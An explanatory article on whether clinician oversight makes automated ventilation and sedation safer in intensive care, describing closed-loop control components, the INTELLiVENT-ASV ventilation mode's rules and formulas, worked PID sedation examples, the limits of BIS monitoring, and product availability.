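# Clinician Oversight of Automated Ventilation and Sedation in Intensive Care: Does It Make Patients Safer?

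## Intensive care, automatic control and the clinician's role

A hospital's intensive care unit treats people whose lungs, heart or other organs cannot keep them alive without help. Many breathe with a mechanical ventilator, which pushes gas into the lungs, and many also receive sedatives to keep them drowsy or asleep. Staff have traditionally set both by hand. Some newer machines adjust the breathing support or the drug dose automatically, and hospitals and manufacturers expect staff to step in when something goes wrong. People disagree about whether that expectation makes patients safer.

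### Breathing support and sedation

A ventilator has to get oxygen into the blood and carbon dioxide out of it. Staff raise blood oxygen mainly with two settings, FiO2 and PEEP. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, from 0.21 (ordinary air) to 1.0 (pure oxygen). PEEP, or positive end-expiratory pressure, is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath so that the small air sacs stay open. The carbon dioxide level depends mostly on the volume of gas breathed per minute, which is the volume of each breath times the number of breaths per minute. For example, breaths of 0.45 litres at 16 a minute give 7.2 litres a minute. Staff monitor carbon dioxide with EtCO2, its level at the end of a breath out, and oxygen with SpO2, the percentage oxygen saturation of the blood estimated by a light sensor on the skin. Arterial blood samples are more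 accurate, but staff take them only occasionally.

Too little oxygen damages organs. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025), in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, put the usual threshold for low blood oxygen at an SpO2 below 90%, roughly where saturation starts to fall steeply. Too much oxygen can also do harm. A review of oxygen trials, *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* (2025), describes a trial of 442 patients with septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure from infection) in which one group breathed pure oxygen for 24 hours. The investigators stopped the trial early because that group had more serious adverse events and more deaths, although the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

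The ventilator can also injure the lung mechanically if the breaths are too large or the pressures too high, which doctors call ventilator-induced lung injury. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping carbon dioxide on target may itself require such breaths. Ventilation can therefore injure the lung even when the carbon dioxide reading is on target.

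Staff sedate ventilated patients largely because a tube in the windpipe is hard to bear. A patient who is sedated too lightly may be frightened, breathe against the machine or pull the tube out. Too much sedation can lower blood pressure, weaken the patient's own breathing and prolong ventilation beyond what the lungs require. Nurses usually judge the depth of sedation by how the patient responds to a voice or a touch. The bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from brain waves, estimates depth continuously on a scale from 0 to 100, with lower numbers indicating deeper sedation.

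The nurse is closest to all this, typically caring for one or two patients. Physicians set the plan, revise it on their rounds and come when called. In North America and some other places, a respiratory therapist looks after the ventilators of several patients; elsewhere, nurses and physicians share that work. "Clinician" means any of these people.

In ordinary intensive care, a clinician reads the monitor, compares the reading with a goal and adjusts the settings. Von Platen and colleagues call this a "clinician-in-the-loop" system. It works only while someone is there to do it. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2025) cites studies in which newborns spent only 16% to 64% of the time in their target oxygen range, and lists nurse staffing and alarm fatigue (staff responding less because alarms are so frequent) among the reasons. According to Felippe, Dias and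 colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, patients on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, are outside the intended blood pressure range for about half of their treatment time.

### The parts of a control loop

In closed-loop control, a machine does the routine part of this work. It repeatedly measures something about the patient, compares it with a target and changes the treatment by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the parts of such a system in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), and oxygen control has all of them.

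The *sensor* is a pulse oximeter, a light clip on a finger or ear that measures SpO2. A clinician enters the *target*, say 92–96%. The *algorithm* works out how far the reading is from the target, which engineers call the error, and uses this to compute a new FiO2. The *actuator* is the gas blender in the ventilator, which mixes oxygen and air to that fraction. The *patient* is also part of the loop, since extra oxygen takes time to reach the blood and its effect varies from person to person and from hour to hour. A *disturbance* is anything else that alters the reading, such as a mucus plug, a change of position or worsening pneumonia.

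Suppose a patient has an SpO2 of 94% on an FiO2 of 0.40 when mucus blocks part of a lung. SpO2 drops to 89%, three points below the target range. The algorithm raises FiO2 in steps, perhaps to 0.50, and a few minutes later SpO2 is back at 93%. Engineers call this disturbance rejection, and von Platen and colleagues treat it as the main task of such a control loop, since clinicians seldom change a target once they have set it. The loop has worked as intended, but the mucus still blocks the lung, and the sign of it is now a raised FiO2 setting instead of a low SpO2 reading.

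SpO2 is the controlled variable in this example, meaning the measurement that the machine is designed to keep on target. It is only an estimate of arterial oxygen saturation, and the FDA asks manufacturers to establish how accurate the estimate is in the patients who will use the device. If the sensor reads four points too high, the patient's actual saturation will be 90% when the machine holds the reading at 94%.

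Ventilators also contain automatic loops that raise none of these issues. When a nurse sets an FiO2 of 0.40, an ordinary ventilator adjusts its own gas blender to deliver 0.40, regardless of the patient's condition. Physiological closed-loop control adjusts treatment in response to measurements of the patient. For sedation, the sensor might be a BIS monitor, the actuator an infusion pump, and a typical disturbance a painful procedure. One patient can have several such loops running at once, which is called multi-target control.

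### Four jobs with one name

These machines are usually described as keeping a human "in the loop". Felippe and colleagues object to treating this as a yes-or-no matter and describe a range, from systems that only advise, through systems that wait for a clinician to confirm each change, to machines that act alone and leave the clinician an emergency override. From here on, an "advisory system" is one that recommends changes, which take effect only if a clinician approves them. "Supervised automation" means that the machine acts without waiting for approval, while a clinician sets targets, monitors and can take over.

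MD PnP (2023), a medical-device research programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, adapted another scale of automation, the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At one level, a machine adjusts a sedative to hold a depth-of-sedation score while the clinician keeps monitoring. At level 3, the machine also does some of the monitoring, and the clinician must be ready to take back control when it signals. Both arrangements count as supervised automation, and a scale that ranks machines can easily miss that the first requires a nurse to notice trouble while the second requires a nurse to respond to an alert. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An assessment of safety therefore needs to classify what the clinician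 does.

| The clinician's job | Example in oxygen control | Advisory system | Supervised automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Setting 88–92% for a patient with chronic lung disease | Yes | Yes |
| Approving each change | Accepting or refusing a rise in FiO2 from 0.40 to 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Watching a machine that acts alone | Noticing that FiO2 has crept up all night | No | Yes |
| Responding to alarms | Coming when SpO2 drops or the clip falls off | Yes | Yes, including alarms about the automatic control itself |

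Choosing an oxygen target takes medical judgement, and the evidence does not settle which target is best for each patient. Mól, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, give 92–98% as an acceptable range for people without lung disease and 88–92% for people with it. In the UK-ROX trial, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients*, tested whether aiming for 90% would reduce deaths within 90 days among ventilated adults, and found that it did not improve outcomes. A later pooled analysis of trials, *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* (2026), favours fitting the target to the illness, with possible benefit from lower targets in sepsis and after cardiac arrest and more caution in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe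 form of lung failure. A well-chosen target benefits the patient, but the clinician sets it in advance, and it does not protect against a sensor that later starts to misread.

Approving a system's recommendations differs most from watching a system that acts alone in what happens when the clinician does nothing. If nobody responds to an advisory system, the treatment stays as it was, which is bad for a patient who is getting worse but harmless if the recommendation was mistaken. A system that acts alone keeps adjusting treatment, whether or not its adjustments are right. Requiring approval therefore mostly causes delay and extra work, as Felippe and colleagues say of systems that require confirmation, whereas a clinician who only watches may miss an error.

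Nothing prompts clinicians to monitor the machine, either. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells designers in its human-factors standard that a user's awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively". Clinicians may accept what the machine does without checking it (automation bias) or look at it less often because they trust it (complacency). The need to monitor the machine is also in tension with the reason for buying it. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (2026) describes the purpose of automation as letting people turn their attention to other tasks while still being able to take control at once. That aim is sensible, but clinicians who are attending to something else may miss a mistake they might otherwise have caught, so a good deal depends on whether something draws their attention back to the machine.

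Alarms are meant to call the clinician's attention back, but they can do so only for trouble that a device detects. The same paper distinguishes clear failures, such as a loss of power, from less clear cases in which the system is not reaching its goal and a clinician has to work out whether the patient or the equipment is the cause. When a device detects a fault, it enters a fallback mode, in which automatic control stops. In FDA's example, a sensor comes off, and the device alerts the user and keeps giving the drug at a preset rate, which is not adjusted to the patient until somebody arrives.

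How quickly a clinician can respond to a problem depends on the setting. The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that the operating room would be a particularly safe environment for closed-loop anaesthesia devices (ASA, 2022). An anaesthetist normally stays with one patient for the whole operation, whereas an intensive care nurse may be busy at another bed, and the ventilator may run for days. A good record in the operating room is therefore weaker evidence of safety in intensive care.

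### The central question

For the same machine, are patients safer when its safety case depends on a clinician stepping in?

A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that a device's risks are acceptable. It depends on a clinician when the safeguard against some hazard is that the clinician will notice it and act. If a device's labelling tells users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, non-binding FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer provide test results showing that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure".

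Clinicians are present in the unit however the automated system is designed, but the design affects how well a patient is protected when no one notices a problem. The same sensor, algorithm and blender could have safeguards that work without anyone's attention, such as a limit on how far the system can change FiO2, a second sensor, or a fallback setting that stays safe until the next routine check.

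A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Say the machine makes *f* dangerous errors per 1,000 patient-days. Clinicians catch a share *p* of them in time, and also do *w* harms by overriding the machine when it was right. Automatic safeguards catch a share *a*, and do *c* harms by stopping treatment that was working. Counting every harm equally, relying on clinicians leaves *f*(1 − *p*) + *w* harms and relying on the safeguards leaves *f*(1 − *a*) + *c*. Clinicians are the better choice when

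*f*(*p* − *a*) > *w* − *c*.

In an invented example, an automated system makes ten errors, each of which causes one harm unless it is caught. Automatic safeguards catch half of the errors but cause 0.5 harms themselves, leaving 5.5 harms. Clinicians' mistaken overrides cause 1 harm, so relying on clinicians instead leaves 4 harms if they catch 70% of the errors and 6 if they catch 50%. Which protection is better therefore depends on *p*, the share of errors clinicians catch, and no one can determine *p* from a device's specification. Real machines combine both kinds of protection, so the practical questions are how much the clinician adds to the automatic safeguards, and whether the designers made those safeguards weaker because they expected a clinician to be there.

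Most clinical trials test whether automation beats manual care, not whether clinician oversight makes automation safer. Mól and colleagues reviewed 21 randomised studies, with 1,577 participants, that compared closed-loop oxygen control with manual adjustment. In the studies they could pool, patients on closed-loop control spent about 25 percentage points more of their time in the target SpO2 range, and staff probably had less work. These findings are useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the machines. But hospital staff were also caring for the closed-loop patients, so the trials measured the combined effect of the machine and the staff. The 25-point gain is compatible with staff catching several serious errors, with there being none to catch, or with staff intervening when they should not have and reducing the gain by a few points.

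The two questions can also have opposite answers. A machine might do far better than manual care and still be safer with safeguards that don't wait for a person. Or it might do no better than manual care, even though the clinicians watching it prevent a great deal of harm. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison in which the machine stays the same and the clinician's role changes, or at least a record of how often people took over, how quickly, and whether they were right to. Felippe and colleagues want studies of blood-pressure controllers to report how often clinicians override the machine, why they do so, and how quickly they respond to alarms. They found that researchers often describe these things in words but don't measure them.

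## How automated ventilation and sedation decide what to do

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a ventilation mode (a program that controls how a ventilator delivers breaths) that automates most of the settings clinicians would otherwise adjust by hand. The Swiss company Hamilton Medical offers it on its ventilators. Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, call it one of the most sophisticated closed-loop modes. It has separate controls for PEEP, FiO2 and minute volume (the volume of gas breathed per minute), and staff can set each to automatic or manual. It is built on an older Hamilton mode, adaptive support ventilation (ASV), which sets the size and rate of the breaths that make up the minute volume.

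### Targets and presets

The clinician first enters the patient's sex and height, and the ventilator computes a predicted body weight. It uses predicted rather than actual weight because lung size depends much more on height than on weight. Botta and colleagues told the hospitals in their trial to measure height rather than estimate it. By the usual formula, a 10 cm error changes predicted weight by about 9 kg, and the breathing volumes scale with predicted weight. For adults, the software treats roughly 0.1 litres per kg per minute as normal. A minute-volume setting of 100% therefore means 7 litres a minute for someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg, and 120% means 8.4 litres.

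The clinician then selects a condition if one applies, choosing from acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), brain injury, and chronic hypercapnia, a long-term high carbon dioxide level usually caused by chronic bronchitis or emphysema. The SpO2 targets below come from Hamilton Medical's *How to select SpO2 targets* (2020), and the other values come from its *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024). Airway pressures are in centimetres of water (cmH2O) and carbon dioxide in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

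| Condition selected | SpO2 target | Starting minute volume | Pressure limit (cmH2O) | Starting FiO2 | Starting PEEP (cmH2O) | EtCO2 alarm limits (mmHg) | Low SpO2 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal lungs) | 93–97% | 100% | 30 | 0.60 | 5 | 30 and 50 | 90% |
| ARDS | 93–97% | 120% | 35 | 1.0 | 8 | 30 and 50 | 90% |
| Chronic hypercapnia | 88–92% | 100% | 35 | 0.60 | Set by hand | 25 and 60 | 88% |
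| Brain injury | 94–98% | 100% | 30 | 0.60 | Set by hand | 30 and 40 | 92% |

These presets are partly a matter of judgement, and the company has revised them. The 2017 version set a target of 96–99% for brain injury. The same 2020 article cites 88–95% as the recommended range for ARDS, but the mode starts ARDS patients at a target of 93–97% and lowers it only as PEEP rises.

The target range for EtCO2 changes with the pressure that the patient needs. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT-ASV* troubleshooting guide describes this as automatic permissive hypercapnia, which means that when ventilation already takes high pressures, the software allows more carbon dioxide instead of raising the pressure further. Brain injury is the exception, because extra carbon dioxide widens the blood vessels in the brain and can raise the pressure inside the skull. Hamilton Medical warns that leaving "Brain injury"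 unselected for a patient who has one may let carbon dioxide and skull pressure rise, while selecting it needlessly leads to slight over-ventilation.

### The size and rate of each breath

ASV picks the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least mechanical work. Seven litres a minute, for example, could be delivered as 14 breaths of half a litre or 28 breaths of a quarter of a litre. Large breaths take more work because the work of stretching the lungs rises with the square of the volume. Small, fast breaths are wasteful because part of each one only fills the airways, where no gas exchange happens. Hamilton's software estimates this dead space at 2.2 ml per kg, or 154 ml in a 70 kg patient.

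The idea goes back to a 1950 paper by Otis and colleagues, as von Platen and colleagues recount. If air flows in and out as a smooth sine wave, the rate of work is

½·*E*·*f*·*V*T² + (π²/4)·*R*·*f*²·*V*T²

where *f* is the breathing rate, *V*T the volume of each breath (the tidal volume), *E* the stiffness of the lungs and chest, and *R* the resistance of the airways. The first term is the work of stretching and the second the work of moving gas through the airways. Now fix the amount of fresh gas that must reach the air sacs each minute, *V*A, and find the rate at which the total is smallest. The answer is the Otis formula:

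*f* = [√(1 + 2*a*·*RC*·*V*A/*V*D) − 1] / (*a*·*RC*)

*V*D is the dead space, and *a* is 2π²/60, about 0.329, when *f* is in breaths per minute. *RC* is the time constant in seconds, which is the resistance multiplied by the compliance (the inverse of stiffness). Lungs with a long time constant empty slowly. The ventilator measures these properties itself, over the first five breaths according to *Capnography and Pulse Oximetry Improve Fast Track Extubation*.

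ASV works from the total minute volume, *M*, which includes the gas wasted in the dead space. Substituting *V*A = *M* − *f*·*V*D turns the formula into

*f* = [√(4 + 2*a*·*RC*·*M*/*V*D) − 2] / (*a*·*RC*)

For a 70 kg patient with normal lungs who makes no breathing effort, *M* is 7,000 ml a minute, *V*D is 154 ml and *RC* is 0.6 seconds, so 2*a*·*RC*·*M*/*V*D is 17.9. Adding 4 gives 21.9, and the square root of that is 4.68. Subtracting 2 and dividing by *a*·*RC*, which is 0.197, gives 13.6 breaths a minute. Each breath is then 7,000/13.6, or about 515 ml, which is 7.4 ml per kg.

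With emphysema and a time constant of 1.2 seconds, the same patient would get 10.9 breaths a minute of 640 ml each, leaving more time to breathe out. With ARDS, a time constant of 0.47 seconds and the preset of 120%, the patient would get 16.6 breaths a minute of about 506 ml. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in real patients in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*. Among patients who were not breathing for themselves, the median tidal volume was 7.5 ml per kg with ARDS, 8.1 with normal lungs and 9.9 with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the group of illnesses that includes emphysema.

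Minimising the work of breathing does not necessarily minimise lung injury, and the formula has no term for injury. A fully passive patient does no breathing work, so for that patient the formula in effect just keeps breaths moderate. Almost 10 ml per kg is at the top of the range that Arnal and colleagues cite for patients without risk factors for ARDS, and above the 6–8 ml per kg they cite for those at risk. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*, INTELLiVENT-ASV now uses an equation by Mead as a second criterion, to keep down the driving pressure, the pressure above PEEP that each breath requires. The pressure limits in the table apply whatever the formulas give.

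### Following carbon dioxide, or the patient's own breathing

After the starting value is set, the software adjusts the minute volume. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2021), it does this in a passive patient to control end-tidal carbon dioxide (EtCO2). It uses the second-highest EtCO2 reading from eight breaths as its best approximation of the carbon dioxide in arterial blood. It raises the minute volume if that reading is above the target range and lowers it if the reading is below, by at most 1 percentage point per breath and always between 70% and 200%.

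Suppose the 70 kg patient develops a fever, produces more carbon dioxide and settles at an EtCO2 of 50 mmHg, when the middle of the target range is 40. The carbon dioxide level is inversely proportional to the amount of fresh gas reaching the air sacs each minute (*V*A), so *V*A has to rise by a quarter, from 4.9 to 6.1 litres a minute, to bring EtCO2 back to 40. The Otis formula then gives 15.6 breaths a minute of about 546 ml each, a minute volume of roughly 122%. At one percentage point per breath, the change takes at least 22 breaths, or about a minute and a half, and the EtCO2 reading takes longer to settle.

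Once the patient has triggered five consecutive breaths, the software switches to controlling the patient's own breathing rate, provided that EtCO2 is not above its range and nobody has selected brain injury. The acceptable range starts at 2 breaths a minute above the ASV target rate and ends at the target rate plus a tenth of the minute-volume percentage. With a target rate of 14 and a minute volume of 100%, that is 16 to 24 breaths a minute. The software increases support if the patient breathes faster than this, which suggests tiring, and reduces support if the patient breathes more slowly. It continues to monitor EtCO2, and returns to controlling it after five machine-delivered breaths or if it exceeds the upper limit by 3 mmHg.

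The controlled variable can change several times in a night without anyone touching the ventilator. To find out why the minute volume has gone up, a nurse must first know which rule was running at the time. The display helps by greying out the measurement not in use.

### Oxygen and PEEP

The software adjusts two settings, FiO2 and PEEP, to meet the SpO2 target. When SpO2 is too low, it raises FiO2 by 10% of its current value every 30 seconds. When SpO2 is too high, it lowers FiO2 by 5% of its current value every 60 seconds. It raises or lowers PEEP by only 1 cmH2O every six minutes.

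Because the steps are unequal, FiO2 rises faster than it falls. An FiO2 of 0.40 goes to 0.44, then 0.48, and passes 0.60 on the fifth step, after about two and a half minutes. Coming down from 0.60 to 0.40 takes eight one-minute steps. If SpO2 is only back within its range, the software waits until ten minutes after the last increase to start lowering FiO2. If SpO2 falls far enough to enter an emergency zone, FiO2 goes straight to 1.0 and an alarm sounds.

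The software chooses which of the two settings to change by comparing the current pair with a curve. When it is raising them, the curve follows tables from the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals that ran major ventilation trials. These tables match higher FiO2 with higher PEEP. If FiO2 is high for the current PEEP, the software raises PEEP; if FiO2 is low, it raises FiO2 first. When lowering the settings, it uses a different curve and reduces FiO2 before PEEP, so that air sacs opened by the pressure are less likely to collapse again.

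The 2021 software could also perform a recruitment manoeuvre, raising PEEP to 40 cmH2O for 20 seconds to reopen collapsed lung. The manoeuvre was off unless a clinician enabled it, and the ventilator suppressed all patient alarms while it lasted. The 2024 manual no longer lists it among the settings.

If the SpO2 or EtCO2 signal is poor for more than 30 seconds, the device enters its fallback mode, in which it freezes the controls that depend on that signal and sounds an alarm.

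### Weaning and breathing trials

Weaning means reducing the ventilator's help until the patient can breathe alone. Quick Wean, an optional function for this, is off when ventilation starts and is unavailable for patients with brain injury. Once someone turns it on, the software raises the EtCO2 target by up to 5 mmHg, which encourages the patient to breathe, and gradually reduces the minute-volume setting to 70%.

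It also checks whether the patient is ready for a spontaneous breathing trial, a short test with very little support. For a typical adult the default criteria include:

- every breath started by the patient
- FiO2 of 0.40 or less and PEEP of 8 cmH2O or less
- no more than 12 cmH2O of pressure support, the extra pressure that the ventilator adds to a breath the patient has started
- tidal volume of at least 5 ml per kg and no more than 35 breaths a minute
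- a rapid shallow breathing index of 105 or less

The index is the breathing rate divided by the tidal volume in litres, so 25 breaths a minute of 0.4 litres each give 62.5, well within the limit. If the patient meets all the criteria for 30 minutes and a clinician has enabled automatic trials, a trial starts. By default, trials start only between 8 am and 8 pm. The minute-volume target drops to 25% and PEEP to 5 cmH2O. Arnal and colleagues, who used the same 25% in their trials, considered it equivalent to 5–7 cmH2O of pressure support. The trial ends early if, for example, the breathing rate rises by more than half or EtCO2 rises by more than 8 mmHg for longer than three minutes.

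After 30 successful minutes, the ventilator signals success and returns to its previous settings. It cannot remove the tube, and Hamilton Medical leaves that decision to the physician. If nobody responds, the patient goes back to full support and the tube comes out somewhat later.

### What the clinician can override

Clinicians can return any of the three controls to manual at any time, or keep it automatic but restrict its range. The default limits for automatic PEEP are 5 and 15 cmH2O, and a clinician can set the upper limit anywhere from 7 to 24. The hospitals in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial of ventilation after heart surgery, set it at 12. For FiO2, the clinician can set a minimum between 0.21 and 0.30 but no maximum. An "Oxygen alert" sounds above a chosen level, but according to Hamilton Medical it "does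 not affect the percentage of delivered oxygen".

The most consequential override is the target shift, which moves the whole EtCO2 or SpO2 range up or down. EtCO2 is normally 2–5 mmHg below the arterial CO2 level, but the gap widens in diseased lungs. In an example from the 2024 manual, the ventilator holds EtCO2 at 45 mmHg while a blood sample shows an arterial level of 55. The clinician wants the arterial level to be 45, so they shift the EtCO2 range down by 10. The software permits EtCO2 shifts of up to 20 mmHg and requires a second confirmation for shifts beyond 5. For normal lungs, it permits SpO2 shifts from −5 to +4 points.

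No sensor in the loop measures that gap, so the correction depends on someone taking a blood sample and acting on the result. Hamilton Medical requires staff to use monitoring that is independent of the ventilator and to compare the sensor readings with blood gas results. Unlike watching the screen for trouble, this comparison is a scheduled check that produces a definite number, and a hospital can audit whether staff did it.

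Arnal and colleagues recorded which automatic controls clinicians switched off in 100 patients, with no comparison group. The patients spent 95% of their ventilation time with every control automatic. Clinicians turned off the oxygen and PEEP controls for a day in seven patients whose SpO2 signal was poor, five of whom were in shock. They turned off the minute-volume control in two others because the gap between EtCO2 and arterial carbon dioxide had widened and the blood had become severely acidic. The numbers are small, but these cases suggest that the sickest patients are the most likely to need manual control.

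### Narrower systems

Dräger's SmartCare/PS automates only weaning. It works in patients who already start their own breaths, and it adjusts only pressure support, while staff set FiO2 and PEEP. Every few minutes it checks breathing rate, tidal volume and EtCO2 against a comfort zone, which for a typical adult is roughly 15 to 30 breaths a minute, more than 300 ml per breath and an EtCO2 below 55 mmHg. It raises support if the patient breathes too fast and lowers it step by step if the patient stays in the zone, until support is low enough for a breathing trial. If the trial goes well, it displays a message suggesting that staff consider taking the patient off the ventilator. SmartCare/PS is thus supervised automation for pressure support and an advisory system for the final step.

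Oxygen-only controllers are narrower still. They read SpO2 and change FiO2, as in the mucus-plug example earlier. Von Platen and colleagues list three commercial ones that grew out of research in newborns: AVEA-CLiO2 from CareFusion, CLAC from Löwenstein Medical and SPOC from Fritz Stephan. They explain that most designs do not adjust PEEP because oxygenation by itself is not a reliable sign of a good PEEP. That is a fair objection to INTELLiVENT-ASV, whose PEEP control responds to SpO2. A research system called *SOLVe* addresses this with a separate loop that adjusts PEEP according to measured airflow, pressure and lung compliance.

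A system that controls only one setting leaves staff with more to do, but they have fewer explanations to consider when something looks odd, because only that setting can have changed without them.

### Closed-loop sedation

Closed-loop sedation usually uses BIS as its feedback signal and aims for 40–60, the range anaesthetists use for general anaesthesia. Some controllers give only propofol, which makes the patient unconscious. Others add remifentanil, a strong painkiller related to morphine that wears off within minutes.

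The second drug, the painkiller remifentanil, is included because a rising BIS may mean that the patient needs more propofol or is in pain, which also arouses the brain. A French research controller changes only remifentanil when the gap between the measured BIS and its target is small, and changes both drugs when the gap is large. Its designers assumed that small disturbances mostly come from pain. The rule also reduces the use of propofol, which lowers blood pressure.

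Most controllers of this kind use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the commonest method in industry generally. The dose is the sum of three terms:

dose = starting dose + *K*p·*e* + *K*i·(sum of *e* over time) + *K*d·(rate of change of *e*)

Here *e* is the error, the BIS reading minus the target. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term grows while an error persists, so the controller eventually reaches the right dose for a patient who needs more than average. The derivative term lowers the dose when BIS is already falling quickly. The three constants *K* set the weight of each term.

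The main difficulty in automating sedation is delay. Propofol has to pass from the blood into the brain, and in one widely used model the difference in concentration between them halves every 1.5 minutes. The BIS monitor adds more delay because it averages the brain-wave signal over a number of seconds. As a result, the reading mostly reflects the old dose for a minute or more after a dose change.

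### One correction, from BIS 70 to 50

In this example, a patient has a BIS of 70 and a propofol concentration of 2.0 micrograms per ml (µg/ml) in both blood and brain. The target BIS is 50. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each extra 1 µg/ml in the brain lowers BIS by 20 points, and the controller's constants are 0.04 for the proportional term, 0.02 for the integral and 0.03 for the derivative, with time in minutes. The pump brings the blood to each new concentration immediately. The controller recalculates every 1.5 minutes, though real ones do so every few seconds.

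| Minutes | BIS | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | New blood concentration (µg/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | +0.80 | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 12 | +0.48 | +0.48 | −0.16 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 58 | 8 | +0.32 | +0.78 | −0.08 | 3.02 |
| 4.5 | 53.8 | 3.8 | +0.15 | +0.96 | −0.08 | 3.03 |

At the start the error is 20, so the controller adds 20 × 0.04 = 0.80 µg/ml. After 1.5 minutes the concentration in the brain has made half of that rise, from 2.0 to 2.4, and BIS has dropped by 8 points. The proportional term is now smaller, but the integral term makes up for part of the decrease. This patient needs a concentration of 3.0. By six minutes BIS is about 52, and nearly all of the extra 1.0 comes from the integral term.

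A more aggressive controller would do worse. With a proportional constant of 0.15, the first step would raise the blood concentration to 5.0. After 1.5 minutes, the brain concentration would reach 3.5 and BIS would be 40, which is 10 points too deep, while the blood would still hold more drug than the brain. The controller would then cut the dose sharply and might leave the patient under-sedated. Smaller constants avoid this overshoot but leave an agitated patient under-sedated for longer.

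Model-predictive control accounts for the delay by using a mathematical model of how the drug spreads and acts to forecast BIS over the next few minutes for different dose sequences. The controller picks the sequence with the lowest score, which might be the sum of squared distances from the target plus a penalty for abrupt dose changes. It then gives only the first dose of that sequence, takes a new reading and repeats the calculation. At 1.5 minutes in the table, BIS is 62 and a PID controller works with an error of 12. A predictive controller would calculate that the drug already in the blood will bring BIS down to 54 without any more being given, so only 4 points remain to correct.

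Such a forecast is only as accurate as the model. If the patient were twice as sensitive to propofol as assumed, the same blood concentration would lower BIS to 38. A predictive controller can correct its model as readings come in, but this is harder in critically ill patients, because failing organs and changing blood flow alter how the body handles drugs from one day to the next.

### Why BIS suits deep sedation

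Intensive care teams now usually prefer light sedation, in which the patient is calm but opens their eyes to a voice and can follow simple instructions. A BIS of 40–60 indicates much deeper sedation, and raising the target to 75 would not solve the problem, because BIS becomes less reliable as the patient becomes more awake.

One reason is that muscle activity can raise the BIS reading. The sensor sits on the forehead, where muscles produce electrical signals from about 30 hertz upwards. These overlap with the brain waves that BIS uses, which extend to 47 hertz. The reading can rise when a lightly sedated patient frowns, chews on the tube or shivers. Suppose muscle activity adds 10 points and the target is 65. The controller will give propofol until the display shows 65, when brain activity alone would give a reading of 55. The patient is then more deeply sedated than intended, even though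 the display is on target. In deep sedation the muscles are quieter and the brain waves slower, so the overlap distorts the reading less.

BIS also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because light sedation is defined by how a patient behaves, which nurses already test directly. The BIS value at which people respond differs between individuals. BIS falls during natural sleep, so a controller could cut the sedative simply because the patient had fallen asleep. BIS also cannot show whether a restless patient is frightened, delirious or in pain, which call for different treatments.

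BIS is most useful when a patient's behaviour gives no information about how awake they are. Some patients with severe ARDS receive drugs that paralyse their muscles, so they cannot respond to a voice even when awake. They need deep sedation anyway, and the paralysis removes the muscle signal from the BIS reading. Using BIS for closed-loop sedation is sensible in these patients, but most intensive care patients are not paralysed.

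### What is on sale

| System | What it adjusts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Minute volume, PEEP, FiO2, weaning | On sale, but not in every country |
| ASV | Size and rate of breaths | On sale, including in the United States |
| SmartCare/PS | Pressure support | On sale |
| AVEA-CLiO2, CLAC, SPOC | FiO2 | Commercially available in 2020 |
| *SOLVe* | FiO2, PEEP, size and rate of breaths | Research system |
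| BIS-guided sedation in intensive care | Propofol, sometimes with remifentanil | Experimental |

Public records only partly show where each product is authorised in late 2026. INTELLiVENT-ASV is in use in Europe. Botta and colleagues planned their trial for ten European hospitals, and Hamilton Medical's *HAMILTON-C1* page for German customers lists it among that ventilator's modes. In 2020 the company stated that it was not available in the US and some other markets. In its 2024 manual, the company says only that not all features are available everywhere, so the current US position is unclear. Clearance of a ventilator does not establish that INTELLiVENT-ASV is available on it, because optional modes can differ by country. *Hamilton G5 Receives FDA Clearance*, for example, mentions ASV but not INTELLiVENT-ASV. The three oxygen controllers were commercial products when von Platen and colleagues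 wrote their 2020 review, but the review does not name the countries that had authorised them.

Closed-loop sedation in intensive care has long remained at the research stage. *Evaluation of the accuracy, safety and robustness of a single-input-single output (SISO)* (2019), an entry in the EU Clinical Trials Register, describes a Belgian trial of model-predictive sedation that finished in September 2009. A Chilean study completed in August 2025, listed on the trial site Syfrah (2024), was still testing what its investigators call a "minimum viable prototype" for giving propofol. It planned to enrol 20 deeply sedated patients, each of whom would spend five hours on usual care and five on the prototype.

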